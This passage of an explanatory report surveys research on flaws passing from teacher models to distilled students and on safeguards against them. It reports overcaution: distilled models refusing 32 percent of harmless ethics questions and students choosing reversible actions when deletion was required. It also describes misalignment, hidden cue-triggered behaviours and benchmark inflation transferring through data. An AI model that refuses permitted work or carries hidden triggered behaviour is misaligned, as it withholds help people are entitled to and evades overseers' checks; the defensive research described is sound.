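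Developers trained the coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B (the student) on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the teacher) at work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 498 of the student's attempts at software problems with 284 of the teacher's. The student used all the kinds of action that the teacher used, but its choices were more predictable, with entropy 0.41 bits lower. This shows that a student can resemble its teacher in how it works as well as in what it produces. But two agents running in the same software would share many actions anyway, and the comparison doesn't test for a flaw.

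### How the training method changes what passes

Most of these students imitated text sampled from the teacher. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with matching the teacher's full probabilities and with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it.

Each teacher was a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned on harmful answers to one kind of request, such as medical advice. The students were copies of the original Llama trained on harmless prompts, either everyday requests across 29 subjects or mathematics problems. For the two methods that used the teacher's text on everyday requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash removed any harmful answers before training. The table shows how often the students gave coherent but misaligned answers. The original Llama's rate was 6.7 percent and the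 teachers' average was 83.3 percent.

| Training method | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's sampled text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher scores the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The students trained on mathematics saw more than six times as many examples per pass but picked up much less misalignment. They still ended up far more misaligned than the original model. Training a student to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities raised the misalignment rate to 21.8 percent even when the text was the correct solutions supplied with the problems.

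The last row is the most surprising, because those students never trained on text the teacher had written. In a further test on Qwen3-14B, Askin and colleagues removed the misaligned answers that a student wrote during training, and the student still became just as misaligned. The safety of this method therefore depends on the teacher, and clean texts don't guarantee it.

Scoring can also be a weaker channel than text, though. When Tang and Yen's teachers only scored the students' own answers, the gap between the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting sides was 7 points for Qwen and 9 for Granite, compared with 28 and 23 when the students imitated the teachers' text. The two studies differ in several ways, including whether teacher and student started from the same weights, so they don't establish which channel is generally stronger.

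Askin and colleagues also separated the influence of the teacher from that of the text. They had a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring supervise a student on text from a model misaligned on summarising sports material. The student was misaligned in 51.7 percent of its answers, almost the same as the 52.8 percent with text from the medical tutoring model. It also misbehaved in the same kinds of task. With the sports teacher and the medical tutoring text, the rate was 12.8 percent. The teacher mostly determined which tasks the student misbehaved in, and the choice of prompts affected how much it misbehaved.

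The main weakness is that every student shared its teacher's starting weights, which favours transfer. Gemini 2.5 Flash also filtered the data and judged the results, so it could have missed the same flaws at both steps, although the researchers checked its judgements against human labels and a second model.

The kind of property the teacher has also matters. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers on the questions of GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, and then had students learn from the teachers' answers to unrelated general questions. The students' average GPQA score rose from 26.3 to 31.1 percent, whether they imitated the teachers' text or matched their probabilities. A developer could therefore remove every benchmark question from a student's data and still get an inflated score.

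The GPQA gain is small, however. The students began near chance on the four-option test and gained about ten correct answers out of 198. The results on ARC-Challenge, a larger test of school science, are more convincing. Qwen3-0.6B's score rose from 50.0 to 57.3 percent after it learned from a teacher trained on practice questions, but fell slightly after it learned from a teacher without that training.

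Mansurov and colleagues also gave teachers a behaviour that appeared only when a prompt contained a particular cue. Students almost never picked it up from sampled text, but they often did when trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Dang and colleagues similarly found that a conditional deleting habit didn't reach students. Training on text alone may therefore give some protection against rare, conditional behaviour, but Mansurov and colleagues ran most of their experiments with only one seed.

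### Flaws that a reader could notice

Some flaws are visible in the data. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write biographies and answers to opinion questions with various gender and cultural biases. They mixed this text with human data and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture, varying the share of model-written text from 5 to 50 percent. They also fine-tuned control models on human data alone.

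After training on the mixture, the model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both, but more for men. When training was repeated with model-written text added each round, the salary gap kept widening and accuracy eventually fell for everyone. Model collapse involves a general loss of quality, but bias can grow at first while results for the majority improve, so an average score may not reveal it.

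Text generated from a neutral prompt, which asked for biographies without mentioning gender, led to larger disparities in hiring recommendations than any of the deliberately biased kinds of text. A developer could therefore get biased data without ever asking for it.

The effect of such data is hard to predict. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. A 10 or 20 percent share of biased text helped Llama with tasks only loosely connected to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but made it worse at detecting misogyny. The main weakness is that the Llama experiments kept the total amount of data fixed, so more model-written text meant less human text, and either change could have affected the results.

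Distilled models already in use show a similar mixture of better and worse behaviour. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared models distilled from stronger reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models of similar size. These are averages over several models:

| Measure (lower is better) | Instruction-tuned | Distilled reasoning |
|---|---|---|
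| Stereotyped answers, ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Stereotyped answers, prompts that encourage bias in general | 1.82% | 8.75% |
| Toxicity, ordinary prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% |
| Private details leaked, direct request | 86.30% | 81.47% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |

The distilled models may have done better on privacy partly because they refuse more often. They also refused 32 percent of harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for the instruction-tuned models.

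It is unclear how much of the stereotyping came from the teachers, because Kini and colleagues compared the students with other models of the same size, not with the teachers. They also matched the models imperfectly. For example, they compared DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepSeek had built the student from a Qwen mathematics model. The student had probably never had Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's safety training, so it might have stereotyped more regardless of its teacher.

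### Judges that favour their own students

A judge model's preference for its own text may extend to student models trained on that text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate student on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

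Let $w_{\text{own}}$ be the share of comparisons a student wins when its own teacher is the judge, and $w_{\text{other}}$ the share it wins when the rival student's teacher is. The researchers measured favouritism as

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}}-\bar w}{\bar w}, \qquad \bar w = \frac{w_{\text{own}}+w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and averaged the result over the two students. If each student won 64 percent of comparisons under its own teacher and 36 percent under the other, the score would be 28 percent.

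That is close to the highest average they found, 27.9 percent, for GPT-4o and Gemini with students built on Qwen2.5-14B. The other pairs that included Gemini scored between 16 and 24 percent. GPT-4o and Llama, however, showed almost no favouritism against each other (−0.1 and 1.7 percent), perhaps because they rate similar answers highly. Li, Sun and colleagues also found favouritism when the judge and teacher were different models from the same family, or when one had learned from the other. Mixing in data from other sources reduced the favouritism.

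No humans judged which answers were better in these experiments, so the results show that the judges disagreed, each favouring its own students, but not which judge was right. A developer who uses one family of models to write the data, filter it and test the result could still mistake a shared style for quality. A judge from another family would make that less likely, provided its preferences actually differ. People can also mistake style for quality, as crowd workers did when they gave high ratings to models that imitated ChatGPT.

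### Benefits that pass to students

The same channels can pass on good behaviour. Askin and colleagues made models misaligned, then trained them with the original, well-behaved model as their teacher. All three training methods lowered misalignment to near the original model's level without any filtering of the data. Misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore. If so, a student without that training might recover less.

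Tang and Yen found that distillation improved both knowledge and caution. All three student models made safe choices more often even when the teacher was the original Qwen3-32B, which they hadn't made more cautious. They didn't compare data filtered for correctness with unfiltered data, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that the filter improved quality. Guha and colleagues had found no significant benefit from such filters.

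Student models can also become too cautious. The harm-avoiding teacher made Qwen2.5-7B pursue its goal less often when only property was at risk (85.4 percent of cases, down from 93.5). Dang and colleagues found a stronger effect in students of the teacher that preferred reversible actions. When deletion was the correct response, such as when company policy required removing an account, those students chose a reversible action 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for the original model. The filter had left reversible actions in the data, so the students may simply have copied them.

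A good teacher model can make one student safer and another less safe on the same test. SORRY-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests. After learning from the original Qwen3-32B, Granite complied with 24.6 percent of these requests, down from 32.7 percent. Qwen2.5-7B learned from the same answers, but its compliance rose from 34.1 to 48.9 percent, even though it had become more cautious in ManagerBench.

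## Tests of safeguards for model-generated data

A developer can guard against inherited flaws at every stage, from choosing the teacher model to testing the trained student. Researchers have tested safeguards for most of these stages, mainly on models of up to 8 billion parameters that they had deliberately given a trait.

### Choosing and testing the teacher

A teacher model with different starting weights than its student usually passes on less through unrelated data, but it can still pass on an attitude through worked answers. Testing the teacher helps only if the tests cover the flaw. For example, Tang and Yen's teacher, which accepted harm, would have passed a refusal test.

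*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for behaviour that nobody has thought to test for. The tester fine-tunes a public model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on a small set of harmless texts. The public model learns the suspect model's ordinary processing, but not behaviour that those texts never trigger. The tester then runs other prompts through both models and looks for the ones that produce the largest differences in internal activity. Prompts close in meaning to the one that triggers the hidden behaviour also stand out, so the tester doesn't have to guess its exact wording.

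The method reliably found hidden behaviour in both the researchers' own models and other people's. It suits behaviour that appears only under narrow conditions. A trait that affects every answer could be harder to find, because the public model might learn it from the harmless texts too. The tester also needs to see the model's internal activity, which companies that sell access to a closed model don't normally allow.

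### Recording sources and filtering the data

Hohensinner and colleagues note that datasets change through manual editing and that earlier versions may become inaccessible. A developer should therefore store the source of each example along with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. This record can't reveal a hidden trait or correct a wrong licence label, but it lets a developer compare or remove sources later.

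Filters can catch wrong answers and leaked benchmark questions, but they have repeatedly missed traits passed on through unrelated data. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) combined a word filter with GPT-4.1 as a judge. Animal preferences still passed to student models through all eight kinds of data in their main test, including lists of names and news summaries. The effect was uneven, with summaries passing on a preference for whales almost completely and one for giraffes not at all.

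Auditors can also look at gradients, which show how a model's internal state would have to change to predict a dataset better. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the gradients over sets of number lists and compared the result with known directions for different animals. In Gemma 2B, the average pointed towards the right animal when the researchers had created the teacher's preference by adding a vector to its internal state. The match was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. The gradients were not useful in either model when the preference came from a system prompt, as it does in most experiments.

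An auditor also needs a list of candidate traits to compare with the gradients. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that they probably would not have identified the preferences without one. So far, gradient auditing can sometimes confirm a suspected trait, but it can't screen a dataset for unknown ones.

### Penalising drift from the starting model

If the data may carry a trait that nobody can see, a developer can limit how far training moves the student. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty to the usual fine-tuning loss:

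$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda(t)\sum_{j}\sum_{k} q_0(k)\,\log\frac{q_0(k)}{q(k)}$$

Here $q_0$ is the starting model's probability for token $k$ at position $j$, and $q$ is the student's. The researchers smooth both sets of probabilities first. If the starting model gives "3" and "8" a probability of 0.5 each, and training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty at that position is about 0.22. It would be zero if the student hadn't moved. The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to its starting point early on and lets it move more freely later.

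The main test used correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems, written by teachers with a favourite animal. The table shows the average rise during training in the probability of naming that animal, and the gain in GSM8K accuracy, both in percentage points:

| Student | Rise in preference, ordinary training | Rise in preference, with penalty | Accuracy gain, ordinary training | Accuracy gain, with penalty |
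|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.07 | 0.03 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.03 | −0.11 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | −0.14 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.86 | 0.32 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.32 | 4.14 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average | 3.32 | 0.85 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

On average, the penalty removed about three quarters of the unwanted rise and lowered accuracy by less than one point, but results varied widely between models. Llama lost 7.3 points of its gain, and Gemma kept almost a third of the unwanted preference. The two larger Qwen models had barely acquired a preference from this data, so their results are weak evidence of how well the penalty works. The result was clearer for Qwen2.5-7B with number lists, where the penalty reduced the rise from 9.1 points to 0.1.

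The penalty also kept the student from picking up a more visible habit, answering in French. A teacher solved the problems in French, and the researchers then questioned the student in English. With ordinary training, the student answered in French 74.6 percent of the time on average. With the penalty, the rate stayed at its original 5.5 percent, but accuracy reached only 51.8 percent, compared with 59.1 percent under ordinary training. Applying the penalty only in the first pass worked better, with 56.4 percent accuracy and 7.3 percent of answers in French. Applying it only in the last pass left 39.1 percent of answers in French and cut accuracy to 42.0 percent.

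Other changes were less reliable. Freezing some of the model's layers only partly reduced the preference and also lowered accuracy. Rewording the prompts often left the preference in place, and stopping training early didn't prevent it.

The penalty requires more memory and an extra calculation by the starting model at every training step. It restricts good changes as well as bad ones, so it might hold back caution learned from a careful teacher, and it doesn't protect against flaws already in the starting model. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to test misalignment but couldn't reliably transmit it to students, so their results cover preferences and style, not dangerous behaviour.

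### Keeping what several datasets agree on

A developer who buys data for the same task from several suppliers can compare what each dataset teaches. Egan and colleagues describe consensus decoding as a way to stop a trait from being expressed when only a minority of the datasets carry it. They point out that it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait from any one dataset. In *Defense via Consensus* (2026), Narang, Tajdini and colleagues add a further step that produces a new student:

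1. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same model on each dataset.
2. The copies write new answers together. For each possible next token, the simplest rule takes the lowest probability that any copy gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.
3. They train a fresh student on the new answers.

If one copy gives "panda" a probability of 0.30 and another gives it 0.02, the rule uses 0.02 before rescaling. A second rule compares each copy with the starting model and keeps a change only if all the copies moved in the same direction.

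In one test, two datasets taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but one also carried a hidden preference for pandas and the other for eagles. The final student model ended 86 percent of its answers with a joke, and its animal preferences rose by only 0.55 points in total. In a more practical test, four datasets taught a model to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also contained bad medical advice. The final student models classified 86 to 88 percent of requests correctly, compared with 66 percent for the starting model, and gave bad medical advice in 2.5 to 5 percent of answers.

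Requiring every copy to agree can also remove a useful skill if even one dataset didn't teach it. When the researchers required only three of four copies to agree, bad medical answers rose from 1 in 80 with one bad dataset to 36 in 80 with three bad ones. The method needs a record of each example's source and a separate model for each source. It would also keep any flaw that all the sources share, which could happen if every supplier used the same teacher model.

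### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Egan and colleagues' own method, STIFLE, searches the weights of several student models for a trait that nobody has identified in advance. One teacher model generates datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same model on each. The method assumes that a trait changes the weights by a similar amount in every student, while useful skills vary from task to task.

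Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in weights from dataset $j$, $\bar\Delta$ the average change and $S$ the matrix that measures how the changes vary around that average. The estimated direction of the trait is

$$\hat u = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

In effect, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose a trait moves the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in four datasets, and a skill moves them by 2, 2, 8 and 8. The skill's average is five times the trait's, but dividing by the variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.56 for the skill. The estimate therefore points almost entirely towards the trait.

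The developer can then edit a student along this direction. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers calculated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on a tenth. A small edit removed the animal preference without reducing performance on the task. A much larger edit let a developer identify the trait, because it made the student mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

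STIFLE always produces a direction, even if there is no trait, so someone has to inspect the results. It can also miss a trait that affects some tasks much more than others. Egan and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, because student models wouldn't acquire such a trait reliably. That seems too optimistic for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations, a case they didn't test. They used the same system prompt for every task, which made the trait unusually consistent, and they tested only one model, with LoRA at rank 8.

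Haselhorst and colleagues' method could help with conditional behaviour in a student, using the student's starting model for comparison. Neither method replaces ordinary behavioural tests, which should also include a control student.

### Watermarks that pass to the student

A watermark can help show whether a student model was trained on a particular model's text. The teacher's developer uses a secret key to favour certain tokens, depending on the words before them. This changes any one sentence only slightly, but a student trained on enough of the text also learns to favour those tokens. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) called this inherited preference radioactivity, and found that training on a model's text is hard to detect under realistic conditions without a watermark.

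*TextSeal* (2026) describes a test with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student trained on solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. The testers ran each solution through the student and recorded its most likely token at each position. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, they used each short run of words only once per solution.

Even a small bias can be strong evidence if it persists over many positions. If half of all tokens are favoured, an unaffected student should choose them about 50 percent of the time. A student that chose them 51 percent of the time over 100,000 independent positions would be more than six standard deviations above that rate.

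*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) found that a student model trained only on a teacher model's scores can also carry a mark. The scoring gave students a recognisable pattern in the form of their answers and the way they solved problems, and this pattern was still detectable after further training. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of asking Claude to grade answers, and such a mark could be useful in cases like this. Anthropic published an explanation of Claude's text watermark in August 2026, six months after the accusation.

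A watermark shows that text from the marked model influenced the student model, but not who requested the text or whether they broke any terms. The model built by the start-up that downloaded Nadia's science answers could carry the same mark as one built by a company that had used fraudulent accounts.

### Proof that a model used the declared data

A cryptographic proof can establish more about the training data, but the developer has to cooperate. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first publishes one fingerprint for the whole dataset, covering each example's source, licence and processing. During training, the system creates a proof that each step used examples from that dataset and followed the declared method. It then combines the proofs for all the steps into one short proof, which an outsider can check without seeing the data.

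Other proofs establish less. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) ties a model to an approved dataset without proving every training step, and can generate a proof in less than a second. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a model's score on a test chosen after the developer has fixed the model's weights, but proves nothing about its training data.

| Method | Size of model tested | Cost of producing the evidence | Cost of checking it |
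|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal watermark | 14-billion teacher, 3-billion student | Watermarking the teacher's text | Running 5,000 solutions through the student |
| Akgül and colleagues' proof of fine-tuning | Not stated | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step | Under 0.2 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues' proof of a test score | 1.1 to 1.5 billion; 13 billion | 41 to 59 seconds; 131 seconds, for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

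At Akgül and colleagues' rates, one pass through 200,000 examples in batches of 64 would need about 15 to 27 hours of proving on a server with four large GPUs. They reduce the computation by using LoRA and approximating some calculations, which made the model 2 to 3 percent worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. Liang and colleagues consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical because of the computation required. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, but without knowing the size of Akgül and colleagues' model, it is hard to tell how far their method would scale.

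Such a proof could help the confidential evaluator described earlier, but it can't show that the dataset's entries are true or that the teacher had no hidden flaw.

### Answers designed to be poor training data

Model providers may prefer to make their models' answers less useful to distillers from the start. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a teacher model chooses its next token. The method uses a small stand-in for the student model to estimate which tokens would make a student worse if it learned from them. The teacher then chooses those tokens more often, but only where they are plausible continuations of its answer.

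Honest users receive the altered answers too, and these can be less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student's accuracy fell by about 40 percent while the teacher's own accuracy on GSM8K fell by 20 percent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that the method can produce garbled reasoning that switches between languages, and proposes an alternative with cleaner text.

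Another approach is to rewrite the reasoning after the teacher model produces it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) aims to keep the information readable for people while making the text harder for a student model to learn from. In its tests, which included human judgements, the rewritten text kept the original information. This approach seems fairer to users than giving them wrong answers, but it could still hinder researchers who have permission to train on the text.

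The US agencies advise altering answers only for suspected distillers, which would affect fewer honest users. But even if a student model trained on the altered answers is less accurate, those answers may carry just as many of the teacher's unwanted traits.

### A specimen provenance record

This invented record describes one synthetic example, the earlier question about a discounted rail ticket. The models and question set are also invented.

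| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | Ticket-00417, version 1, with a fingerprint of the prompt and answer |
| Teacher and version | Larch-70B 2.1, fine-tuned from Larch-70B-Base |
| Instructions to teacher | "Solve the problem and show your working." Temperature 0.7 |
| Prompt source | Question 88 in PercentPractice 1.2, written by a hired teacher |
| Terms | Prompt: CC BY 4.0. Answer: Larch licence of 3 March 2026, which allows training other models |
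| Filters | Arithmetic check 1.3: passed. Personal details filter 2.0: passed. Overlap with 14 listed benchmarks: none found |
| Judge | Alder-Judge 1.0, from another developer: 4 out of 5 for clarity |
| Later changes | None |
| Date | Generated 14 October 2026, filtered 15 October 2026 |
| Used in | Student training run 12 |

If the developer discovered a bug in version 1.3 of the arithmetic check, it could find every answer that version had approved. If it discovered benchmark questions in PercentPractice, it could find the affected examples and the student models trained on them. The terms entry would help settle a licensing dispute because it shows which version of the licence applied when Larch wrote the answer. Comparing the teacher with the judge would show whether a model had graded its own work, and comparing the teacher's starting model with the student's would show whether they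 shared starting weights.

The teacher's instructions are easy to leave out of the record, but in many of the owl experiments they would have revealed the preference immediately. They wouldn't reveal a flaw that Larch acquired in its own training, but if someone later noticed that flaw in one student, the record would show which other students learned from the same version of Larch and needed testing.
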